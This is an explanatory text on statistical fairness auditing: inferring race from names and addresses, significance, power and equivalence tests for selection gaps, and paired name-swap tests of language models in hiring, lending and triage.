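Chen and colleagues give an extreme example of how pooling can distort a measured gap. A high-income neighbourhood has 70 loan applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and a low-income neighbourhood has 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second. The true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who labels everyone by their neighbourhood's majority group will measure rates of 100% and 0%. The measured gap is 100 points even though 70% of the labels are right, because every B applicant mislabelled as A got a loan and every A applicant mislabelled as B was refused.

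In this method, called thresholding, the auditor assigns a person to a group when the probability passes some cut-off. Chen and colleagues propose weighting instead, which counts each applicant from the high-income neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B. Weighting gives the correct gap of 40 points here because A and B applicants from the same neighbourhood have the same chance of a loan.

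Weighting fails when approval rates differ between groups within a neighbourhood. Suppose the lender approves 80% of A and 70% of B in the high-income neighbourhood, and 30% of A and 20% of B in the low-income one. The true gap is now 30 points. The lender approves 77% of all applicants in the first neighbourhood and 23% in the second, so thresholding gives a gap of 54 points. Weighting gives 22 points, because it applies each neighbourhood's overall approval rate to both groups and so misses the discrimination within each neighbourhood.

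Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, inferring race only from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract. Thresholding exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Weighting understated them, because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and made the exaggeration worse. The low cut-off did well here only because two errors partly cancelled, so a low cut-off isn't reliably better. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, thresholding could err in either direction.

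Auditors often use regression to compare people who are alike in other respects, but Xin and colleagues show that this doesn't remove the problem. They matched the North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age group and sex, and estimated how much more each minority group paid than white voters. The controlled figures adjust for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment.

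| Extra premium, dollars a month | Self-reported race | BIFSG labels | Self-reported, with controls | BIFSG, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Black | 2.66 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |

BIFSG inflated the Black gap by 29% without controls and by 31% with them. It shrank the Asian and Hispanic gaps without controls but barely changed them with controls, so no single factor would correct all three gaps.

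To find out why, Xin and colleagues gave every voter the average premium for their self-reported race and repeated the comparison with BIFSG labels. The Black gap fell to $1.71, as in the simple 80% example, because white voters labelled Black pulled the average down. The rise to $3.42 must therefore come from which people BIFSG mislabels. BIFSG tends to assign people to the group that predominates in their area, so it misses many Black voters in mostly white ZIP codes. The people it does label Black live disproportionately in mostly Black ZIP codes, where premiums were higher.

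The data exaggerate this effect somewhat. The premiums are averages for a standard driver with a clean record, not what each voter paid, so two voters of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code always have the same premium. Address would matter less in a hiring audit. Earlier studies that Xin and colleagues review also found errors in both directions, with several mortgage studies overstating gaps and a study of loan approvals understating them.

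### What names and addresses leave open

Even perfect probabilities of group membership may not be enough to determine the size of a gap. Suppose an auditor knows only that 100 people applied from an area, half of them Black and half white, and that the lender approved 50. The lender might have approved all the white applicants and no Black ones, or the reverse, so the gap in approval rates could be anything up to 100 percentage points in either direction.

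Kallus and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation when one dataset contains decisions, another contains race, and only proxies connect them. They show how to calculate the narrowest range that must contain the true gap. The range shrinks as the proxies better predict either race or the decision. For example, if the lender had approved all 100 applicants, both approval rates would be 100% regardless of race, so the gap would be zero.

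In a test on mortgage applications, with county and income as proxies, the ranges contained the true gaps but were so wide that all of them included zero. The public data have no surnames, so the test couldn't use BISG, which might give narrower ranges. Kallus and colleagues got a clearer result when they examined a formula for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, with genetic variants as proxies. These variants are related both to ethnicity and to the dose a patient needs. The range was narrow enough to show that the formula was less likely to identify a need for a high dose in Asian patients than in others, but it couldn't establish even the direction of the gap between Black and white patients.

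### Corrections and how well they work

An auditor has to add an assumption to get a single figure instead of a range. Weighting assumes that race makes no difference to the outcome once name, address and other recorded facts are the same, which would rule out much of the discrimination an audit is looking for. McCartan and colleagues' method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), instead assumes that *surname* makes no difference once race, address and the other facts are the same.

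A small example shows why that helps. In one area, 90% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 10% are white, and a lender approves 42% of them. For a second surname, equally common there, the proportions are reversed and the lender approves 58%. If *b* and *w* are the approval rates for Black and white applicants, and the surname itself has no effect, then

$$0.9b+0.1w=42\%, \qquad 0.1b+0.9w=58\%$$

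The solution is *b* = 40% and *w* = 60%, a gap of 20 points, whereas weighting the same data gives a gap of 12.8 points. BIRDiE extends the solving approach to thousands of surnames at once, using a statistical model to handle the noise.

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on party registration in North Carolina, where the voter file records race. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular BISG estimate was 24.1 points, and the BIRDiE estimate was 48.5. Across their tests, BIRDiE cut errors by up to 84%. They then applied it to US tax records and found that far fewer Black and Hispanic filers than white and Asian filers claimed the tax deduction for mortgage interest. The tax authority has no self-reported race data to check that result against.

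BIRDiE's assumption fails where decision-makers react to names, as the employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment did. McCartan and colleagues suggest that weighting may be better when a manager sees applicants only on paper. The manager can respond to race only through what is on the page, so weighting's assumption is plausible if the auditor has the same information. An auditor therefore needs to find out how the system makes its decisions before choosing a correction.

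Using address can cause a separate problem. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) considers a version of BISG that uses surname alone. If the assumptions fail because of location, this version's estimates still approach the correct value as the data grow, but they are noisier.

Chasalow and colleagues address a different limitation, the lack of name tables outside the US and for smaller ethnic groups. Their method, list-powered BISG, starts from lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. The lists alone would be misleading. For example, one list of Asian surnames included Lee, but most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black. The method corrects for this by checking how similar names are distributed across areas with different populations. When combined with BIRDiE on US voter files, it gave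 nearly the same disparity estimates as ordinary BISG. It also performed well at inferring Lebanese voters' religious sects.

In their Florida data, keeping the probabilities gave a more accurate estimate of the white share of the electorate. Giving each voter the most probable race overstated that share by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4. This comparison tests only group sizes, and a method that estimates those accurately can still misestimate the gap in outcomes.

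An organisation that can lawfully ask people their race or sex should therefore collect self-reports from at least a random sample of those it assesses. The auditor can then compare outcomes between the self-reported groups and check whether the inferred labels give the same result for that sample. Error rates measured on North Carolina voters are a poor substitute, because a lender's applicants may have different names and live in different places, and the decisions about them may depend on different factors.

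## Deciding whether a measured gap is real and large enough to matter

After assigning groups and calculating selection rates, an auditor has a figure like the impact ratio of 0.8 in the opening example. A biased tool could have produced that ratio, but so could an unbiased tool, by chance, with a particular batch of applicants. Even a gap that chance can't explain may be too small to justify action. The auditor therefore has to judge separately whether chance could explain the gap and whether the gap is large enough to matter.

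### Testing for chance

The usual check is the pooled two-proportion z-test:

$$z=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}, \qquad \hat p=\frac{n_1s_1+n_2s_2}{n_1+n_2}$$

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their sizes, and *p̂* is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is the standard error, the typical gap that chance alone would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. If a tool treats the groups alike, *z* falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. Auditors conventionally call such a result statistically significant.

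In the opening example the tool selects 90 of 200 people, so *p̂* is 0.45 and the standard error is 0.070. Dividing the gap of 0.10 by 0.070 gives a *z* of 1.42. The table adds two larger cases. The p-value is the chance that an even-handed tool would produce a gap at least as large as the one measured.

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | *z* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 | 1.42 | 16% |
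| 500 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.80 | 4.49 | under 0.001% |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.83 | 0.5% |

The first two cases have the same ratio, but only the second is hard to attribute to chance. The third has a gap of two points and a ratio far above four-fifths, yet it is stronger evidence of a real difference than the first, because almost any gap becomes statistically significant with enough people.

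The test is used to judge whether the tool would keep favouring men among future applicants like the 200 in the first case. An employer might object that those 200 are everyone who applied, so no sampling or luck is involved. The ten-point gap is a fact about them, but it doesn't establish how the tool would treat future applicants.

OFCCP, the US Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, used this test for pools of 30 or more people, with a threshold of 2.0. According to its *Employee Selection Procedures*, the office generally didn't pursue a ratio below 0.8 unless the gap was also statistically and practically significant.

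### The four-fifths rule as a statistic

The four-fifths rule does not account for sample size, so it is much less reliable when groups are small. Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants regardless of sex. With ten men and ten women, one sex's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's 56% of the time. With 100 of each, this happens about 11% of the time, and with 1,000 of each, almost never.

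The rule also misses real gaps. If the true selection rates are 40% and 30%, the true ratio is 0.75, but an audit of 100 people from each group will measure a ratio of 0.8 or more over a third of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, written soon after US officials announced the threshold, warned of large errors in both directions.

An employer with a small gap in hiring rates can also fail the four-fifths rule while one with a large gap passes, and more data doesn't fix this. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, by Raghavan and Kim, illustrates the problem with two employers. One hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, a gap of half a percentage point, and fails because the ratio is 0.75. The other hires 90% and 73%, a gap of 17 points, and passes because the ratio is 0.81. The employer that passes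 rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants, while the employer that fails rejects nearly everyone from both groups.

A lenient cut-off tends to bring the ratio of selection rates close to 1, because almost everyone in each group passes. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), a language model scored candidates from 1 to 5 and gave only 5% of them a score below 3. With a pass mark of 3, the selection rates were close to parity for both race and gender. An auditor should therefore report each group's selection rate and the difference between the rates, as well as the ratio.

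### Small numbers

The z-test relies on an approximation that works badly when few people are selected or rejected. For example, if a tool selects 8 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the formula gives a *z* of 2.25, which looks significant.

Fisher's exact test instead counts the possible selections. The tool selected 11 people out of 20, and there are 167,960 ways to do that. In 5,860 of them at least 8 of the 11 are men, and in another 5,860 at least 8 are women. If every set of 11 were equally likely, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be 11,720 ÷ 167,960, or 7%. The gap is not significant at the 5% level, even though the impact ratio is only 0.38. Raghavan and Kim note that American courts have used Fisher's test, with cut-offs of 10%, 5% or 1%.

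Some groups are too small for any gap to reach significance. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate that if a system rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before an auditor can conclude that the system disadvantages it. If the system treated a group of 35 like everyone else, it would still reject all of them about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵), and a two-sided test at 5% allows 2.5% in each direction.

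When fewer than 30 people are selected or rejected, either inside a group or outside it, Ferrara and colleagues replace the z-test with a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a weak assumption about the rates and updates it with the counts. This gives a more realistic range of uncertainty but can't make up for missing data. The EEOC guidelines suggest also considering results from a longer period or from similar uses of the same procedure elsewhere. An auditor who does this should still compare the groups within each period or site, since pooling can hide a gap or create one.

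### Intervals and repeated records

A confidence interval shows size and certainty together, as a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For an impact ratio *r*, where the tool selects *x*₁ of *n*₁ people in one group and *x*₂ of *n*₂ in the other, a common 95% interval starts from logarithms:

$$\ln r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{x_1}-\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{x_2}-\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

In the opening example, this is −0.223 ± 0.310. Converting back from logarithms gives a range of 0.59 to 1.09, so the data are consistent with anything from a severe disadvantage for women to a slight advantage. With counts of 500 and 400 out of 1,000 each, the range is 0.73 to 0.88. With 5,000 and 4,800 out of 10,000 each, it is 0.93 to 0.99.

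Many fairness measures have no convenient formula for their uncertainty, so auditors often use the bootstrap. A computer draws records at random from the original set, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the measure, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

*Same Model, Different People* (2026) shows why a pass or fail verdict needs an interval around the measured gap. The study ran the same models under different numerical settings, such as lower precision, and checked whether gaps stayed within a limit of 0.05. In one set of comparisons, changing the settings changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the limit and none of the other 43.

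All these methods assume that each record is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the 200 people in the opening example each apply ten times and get the same answer every time. The log would then contain 500 successes in 1,000 applications from men and 400 in 1,000 from women. The *z* value would rise from 1.42 to 4.49, even though the auditor has no more evidence than the original 200 decisions provided.

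Records in real data are often not independent. The vendor pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for 330 days, so one person's applications to different jobs were far from independent. Hospital records contain several visits by the same patient. Matched pairs, like the two versions of a résumé in a paired test, need a method such as McNemar's test. For other repeated records, the auditor can bootstrap by resampling people instead of single records, or use clustered standard errors, which treat each person's records as one group.

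### Many comparisons at once

Suppose an auditor checks 100 jobs, and the tool treats men and women alike in all of them. Testing each at the 5% level will produce five false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the p-value for each of the 100 jobs must be at or below 0.05 ÷ 100 = 0.0005. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. It also misses many real gaps, especially in small samples, as *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) warns.

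The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to subgroups in these steps:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *k*-th smallest with 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and find the largest *k* for which the p-value is no higher than that limit.
3. Flag that comparison and every one with a smaller p-value.

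Suppose an auditor runs ten comparisons. Five give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, and the other five give p-values above 0.1. Without correction, the auditor flags the first five at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction lowers the limit to 0.005, so only two are flagged. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits rise in steps of 0.005, so the fourth p-value passes (0.019 against 0.020) but the fifth does not (0.030 against 0.025), and four are flagged.

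*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that if no group is worse off, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate is the chance of raising any flag. Both corrections then give the same protection. They differ when some gaps are real, because Benjamini-Hochberg allows a few false flags in order to find more of the real gaps.

How strictly an auditor should guard against errors depends on how harmful those errors would be. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) audited COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, across 58 groups defined by race, sex and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above the overall rate, and allowed 10% of the flags to be false on average. To certify that a model performs adequately, they require bounds that hold for every group at once, because they consider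 a false certificate more harmful than a false flag.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change an audit's main result. Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and *z* was at least 1.96. By that test, 17.6% of the positions they could check had an adverse impact on Black applicants. A Benjamini-Hochberg correction reduced that share to 10.6%, and reduced the share for Hispanic applicants from 6.1% to 0.8%.

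They reported the corrected figures as their main result but argued that the uncorrected ones may be equally relevant to enforcement, since an agency may investigate particular employers. Another reason to look at both is that a corrected result depends on how many other comparisons the auditor ran. A p-value of 0.004 remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests but not for 100, so a vendor could hide a real gap by adding irrelevant comparisons. An auditor can treat uncorrected flags as leads and retest them on new applicants. If luck produced the first result, there is a 2.5% chance of another significant gap in the same direction.

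### What a non-significant result leaves open

The opening example's *z* of 1.42 doesn't show that the tool treats men and women equally. If the tool's true rates were 50% and 40%, an audit with 100 people in each group would find a significant gap only about 30% of the time. The chance that a test will detect a gap of a given size, if the gap exists, is called its statistical power.

*KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, gives a formula for the smallest gap that an audit can reliably detect. With a 5% significance level and the customary 80% power, it is

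$$d=(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the average rate and *n* the number of people in each group. For *p* = 0.45 and *n* = 100, the result is 0.197, so the opening audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points. To plan an audit that can detect a ten-point gap, solve for *n*:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.45 \times 0.55}{0.10^2}=388.1$$

The auditor needs 389 people in each group to detect the gap, and four times as many to detect a gap half as large. When few people are selected, detecting the same impact ratio takes far more data. If the selection rates are 5% and 4%, the ratio is again 0.8, but the auditor needs about 6,700 people in each group.

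Error rates such as the false negative rate use only some of the people in a group. The false negative rate uses only actual positives, so a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 5% supplies just 50 cases. *KAISEN* therefore bases its calculation on the smallest group's count of relevant cases.

Low statistical power is common. According to *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025), test sets in research on higher education rarely exceed 2,000 people, and differences in power may explain why some studies find bias where others don't. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulated a 15-point gap in a subgroup. The paper's method detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper advises auditors to call an undetected gap unresolved and to publish the group's size and the smallest gap the audit could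 have found.

To show that a gap is small, an auditor has to reverse the burden of proof. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as some tolerance, and the system passes only if the data rule that out. Drug regulators use the method to establish that two medicines work alike, and Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, propose it for insurance and lending. With a tolerance of 0.8, the true ratio has to lie between 0.8 and its inverse, 1.25. If the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside that band, the system passes. If it lies entirely outside, the system fails. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which doesn't count as a pass. (The interval is 90% because the method runs two one-sided tests at 5% each.)

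The three cases from the start of the section come out like this:

| Men and women selected | 90% interval for the ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 40 of 100 | 0.62 to 1.04 | Insufficient information |
| 500 and 400 of 1,000 | 0.74 to 0.87 | Insufficient information |
| 5,000 and 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.94 to 0.98 | Pass |

The last tool passes even though its gap is statistically significant. In the middle case the gap is real, but the true ratio could be above or below 0.8. The method is hard for small organisations to use, because even a tool that selects exactly half of each group in the long run must be tested on about 345 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing.

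Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used equivalence tests on five language models that ranked applications under names suggesting different races. They set the tolerance at 0.067 rank positions, the largest ranking gap in an earlier study. Their first hiring sample was too small to rule out a gap of that size. After adding 12,000 ranked applications, they could rule out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 positions. They disclosed that they decided to add the data after seeing the first estimate. That decision makes the result somewhat weaker than one from a fixed plan. For lending and medical triage, the smallest gaps they could detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so penalties of 0.067 positions remain possible there.

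### Adjusting for job-related factors

A gap can be real, meaning chance didn't produce it, and still be weak evidence of bias in the tool. Applicants may differ in experience or qualifications, so auditors often compare people who are alike in those respects. They can split the data into groups to account for one factor, but they usually use regression to account for several. Regression estimates the gap between people with the same values of all the chosen factors, which are called controls.

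Vohra and Ravikiran needed such an adjustment in their study. In one part, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 on a five-point scale and those with white names averaged 3.43. But a flaw in the schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications more often. When they compared names on the same applications, the gap almost disappeared.

The same arithmetic can hide discrimination. Suppose a tool recommends warehouse staff for promotion, and a certain factor raises everyone's chances:

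| | Men recommended | Women recommended |
|---|---|---|
| With the factor | 30 of 60 | 15 of 30 |
| Without it | 4 of 40 | 7 of 70 |
| All | 34 of 100 | 22 of 100 |

The overall impact ratio is 0.65, but the gap is zero after adjusting for the factor. The tool recommends half of the men and half of the women who have the factor, and a tenth of the men and a tenth of the women who don't.

Adjusting for experience of running a shift removes a misleading gap if the new job really requires that experience, but adjusting for ratings from managers who mark women down hides the discrimination by treating its result as a legitimate difference. The numbers are identical in both cases, so no statistical test can distinguish them. The auditor has to find out how the factor came about. Even shift experience is a doubtful control if the employer gave men most of the chances to acquire it.

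Controlling for a proxy input can also hide a gap. The hypothetical tool that prefers applicants from north of the river shows no racial gap once an auditor controls for address, because the tool produces the gap through address.

Leaving out a legitimate factor can mislead in the other direction, and people often disagree about whether the auditor measured it properly. Huang and Hooker analysed quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers for one standard driver across 923 ZIP codes. Average premiums were $482 a year in ZIP codes with a non-white majority and $356 in the others. After they controlled for the state's figures on insurance losses and for location in Chicago, every insurer still charged more in the majority non-white areas, by $34 to $158. The industry had disputed an earlier analysis of the same data, arguing that average losses across all insurers are a poor measure of the risk each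 one faces. If so, some of the remaining gap may reflect risk. But the Chicago control may have removed part of a real disparity if insurers charge more throughout the city for reasons unrelated to risk.

Huang and Hooker also found that the usual standard errors were wrong for these data. A pricing algorithm always returns the same price for the same customer, so the scatter around a regression line comes from the regression's failure to match the pricing rule, not from random noise as the standard formula assumes. Correcting the standard errors changed them by a factor of up to 2.6, making some larger and others smaller.

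An auditor should choose the controls before seeing the results, give a reason for each, and publish the gap with and without them. If one control removes most of the gap, the auditor should investigate that factor next.

### Combining size and certainty

Before looking at the data, the auditor also has to decide what counts as a large gap. In the table below, a gap is large if the impact ratio is under 0.8, but a different threshold may suit other decisions.

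| | Statistically significant | Not significant |
|---|---|---|
| **Large gap** | Example: 500 and 350 of 1,000 (ratio 0.70). Look for the cause, and ask the organisation to justify the gap or reduce it. | Example: 3 and 2 of 10 (ratio 0.67). Treat as unresolved. Collect more data, and inspect the individual decisions in the meantime. |
| **Small gap** | Example: 5,000 and 4,800 of 10,000 (ratio 0.96). The gap is real. Consider how many people it affects and how cheaply the organisation could remove it. | Example: 50 and 48 of 100 (ratio 0.96). Run an equivalence test before reporting that the groups fare alike. |

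The bottom-right example is the easiest to misread. Its 95% interval runs from 0.72 to 1.27, so a serious gap in either direction remains possible.

A small but statistically significant gap can also deserve action. In the example, 200 more women would have advanced at the men's rate. If a tool screened a million women at the same rates, it would turn away 20,000 more than it would at the men's rate. A tolerance meant for differences between real applicants is also no reason to accept a gap caused by names alone, like the one Kline and colleagues found.

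## Testing language models with applications that differ only in identity cues

Paired tests of language models are cheap. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, bought tens of thousands of answers from commercial services for $14.68. Many researchers have run such tests, and their results conflict. Some find that models favour white or male names, some find the opposite, and some find no gap. The studies differ in the models they test, the names they use, the questions they ask and the form of answer they allow.

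### Building a paired test

A typical test follows these steps:

1. Collect base profiles that contain no name, race or sex, and that leave the answer open. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included each patient's own pain rating in the case, and two of their four models returned that number every time. A copied number can't depend on race, so they took the ratings out.
2. Choose the identity cues. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 full names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, from a database that Elder and Hayes had validated.
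3. Cross the profiles with the names, so that every profile appears under every name. Vohra and Ravikiran had 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, which made 12 × 40 = 480 applications per field.
4. Keep the prompt the same. Gao and colleagues told every model to act as a hiring manager, then gave it one job posting and one candidate.
5. Fix the form of the answer, such as a yes or no, a rating, a ranking of several candidates or a salary.
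6. Send some identical requests more than once, to see how often the answer changes when the application doesn't.
7. Compare the answers within each profile, and correct for the number of comparisons.

Crossing names with applications is easy to get wrong. Suppose an auditor assigns four names, one white, one Black, one Hispanic and one Asian, in rotation to a list of 12 applications. Because 12 is a multiple of four, the first, fifth and ninth applications get the white name on every pass through the list. If those three are stronger than the rest, the white name will score higher even if the model is unbiased. A flaw of this kind produced the misleading racial gap that Vohra and Ravikiran found in one part of their own data.

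### What a name signals

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) cites research showing that names signal education, income and citizenship as well as race. People also rate some names as more foreign than others. A lower score for a Hispanic name might therefore reflect an association with immigration or poverty. The applicant loses the interview either way, but the test doesn't identify which association the model has learned.

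The choice of individual names can also affect the result. Young and Matthews used two names for each group in their first study. One Google model, gemma3, rated pain slightly higher for every other group than for white men, but nearly all of the difference came from one white man's name. On a scale from 0 to 10, the other patients averaged 0.133 points above Greg Baker and 0.010 above Todd Walsh. A test with Greg Baker as its only white man would have shown a small bias against white men.

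Models may also fail to recognize the group a cue is meant to signal. Keita and colleagues added names and other hints of background, such as membership of an ethnic association, to résumés and then asked four models to identify each applicant's group. The models were almost always right about Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions. They identified only 48% of Native American versions and 8% of white ones, and in most of the other cases they answered that they couldn't tell. In such a test, the "white" applicants may in effect represent people of no stated background.

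### McNemar's test and the change between model generations

Gao and colleagues built four pairs for each of 6,006 real job postings, giving 24,024 pairs. The gap comes only from the discordant pairs, where one version gets a yes and the other a no. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white-named version in 953 pairs and only the Black-named version in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, divided by the total, is the gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

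If names had no systematic effect, the 1,396 discordant pairs would split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(|953-443|-1)^2}{953+443}=\frac{509^2}{1{,}396}\approx 186$$

Here *b* and *c* are the two discordant counts, and subtracting 1 corrects for counts being whole numbers. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The table shows the formula's results for five of the 14 models.

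| Model and release | Yes to white name only | Yes to Black name only | Gap in points (+ favours white names) | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 143 |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, March 2026 | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | 47 |

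Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If an auditor ignored the pairs and ran an ordinary two-proportion z-test on Gemma's results, *z* would be about 1.5, which isn't significant. Differences between jobs and candidates would obscure the small effect of the name, whereas they cancel out in McNemar's test.

GPT-oss-120b has almost no average gap, yet changing the name changed its answer in 2,803 pairs, or 12%. Particular names may have affected the answers, or the model may give different answers to the same application. Gao and colleagues can't tell which, because they got only one answer for each version. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, but that doesn't guarantee the same answer every time.

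The results for sex follow a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align their models changed the direction of the bias. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and only one of the 14 models dates from before 2024. Models from the same company also differ. Llama-3.3-70B, which came out four months after the smaller Llama model in the table, showed no clear racial gap.

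### How often answers change on their own

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) measured this instability by having four models score 572 CVs against job descriptions seven times, without changing anything, and ranking the CVs within each occupation. On average, 30% of the candidates on GPT-6 Luna's usual five-person shortlists were missing from any one run's shortlists, compared with 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The other two were "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Their shortlists barely changed, with an average of 3% of candidates missing for JEV and none for Laya.

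To interpret a paired test, an auditor needs to know how often results change when the application stays the same and when it states a different identity. Half of the candidates in GPT-6 Luna's top fives dropped out when Ul Haq and colleagues added a line stating that a candidate was Asian, compared with 39% when the line said the candidate was white and 30% when nothing changed.

Neither GPT model showed a statistically significant effect of identity on average scores or ranks. JEV did, although none of its effects on scores exceeded 0.37 points out of 100. Effects that small were detectable because JEV's scores hardly vary. A gap of the same size in GPT-6 Luna's scores could easily go undetected because those scores vary more. An auditor who looks only at statistical significance may therefore conclude that the model with the most consistent scores is the most biased.

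The choice of baseline can also mislead. Adding a white name to an anonymous CV lowered it by 1.54 places in Laya's ranking, and adding a Black name lowered it by 2.00. Most of the drop for the Black name therefore came from adding any name, and the estimated effect of race is the difference between the two drops, 0.46 places.

Some services let an auditor set the seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices. Comparing two patients on the same seed can remove much of the noise, but the baseline then has to handle seeds the same way. In one of Young and Matthews' tests, gemma3 changed its decision on strong opioids in 17.9% of pairs with the same patient and different seeds, but in only 5.7% of pairs with different patients and the same seed. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that changing the patient's race or sex made the model more consistent. When both comparisons used different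 seeds, the rates were 17.9% for the same patient and 19.3% for different patients.

### Rating, ranking and position in the list

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) tested whether the form of the question explains why earlier studies disagree. Lukk made eight versions of each of 75 hand-written appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, for a total of 600 requests. Fourteen models rated the appeals one at a time, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among them.

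On a five-point rating scale, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white ones, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored higher, but by less. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below white ones. Hispanic claimants also placed slightly lower, though chance could explain that gap, and Black claimants showed no clear difference. All these effects were tiny. The cause of the hardship mattered far more. People in need through no choice of their own, for example after a layoff, received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused the hardship.

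Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They planned 36 comparisons across four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female), the three fields, and three forms of answer (a rating, a yes or no, and a ranking). None showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, applications with Black names received slightly higher ratings, by 0.047 points, about half of Lukk's figure.

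Such a result could mean that the test was too weak. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps of known size in the triage rankings and ran their usual analysis. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but the uncertainty ranges for both included zero. The method therefore detects large gaps reliably, but not gaps as small as the ones in dispute.

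Their equivalence tests are stronger evidence. For ratings, they set the tolerance at 0.090 points, Lukk's figure for Black claimants, and ruled out a difference that large in all three fields. Hiring passed only narrowly, because a difference of up to 0.084 points remained possible. For rankings, they could rule out a penalty as large as Lukk's only in hiring.

Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. The effects pointed in the same directions as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero. Something about the charity appeals may produce the reversal, though the study can't show what. The ranking instructions also differed, with Vohra and Ravikiran allowing ties and Lukk asking for an order of priority. A model that has to rank two identical applications must separate them somehow, perhaps by name or position in the list.

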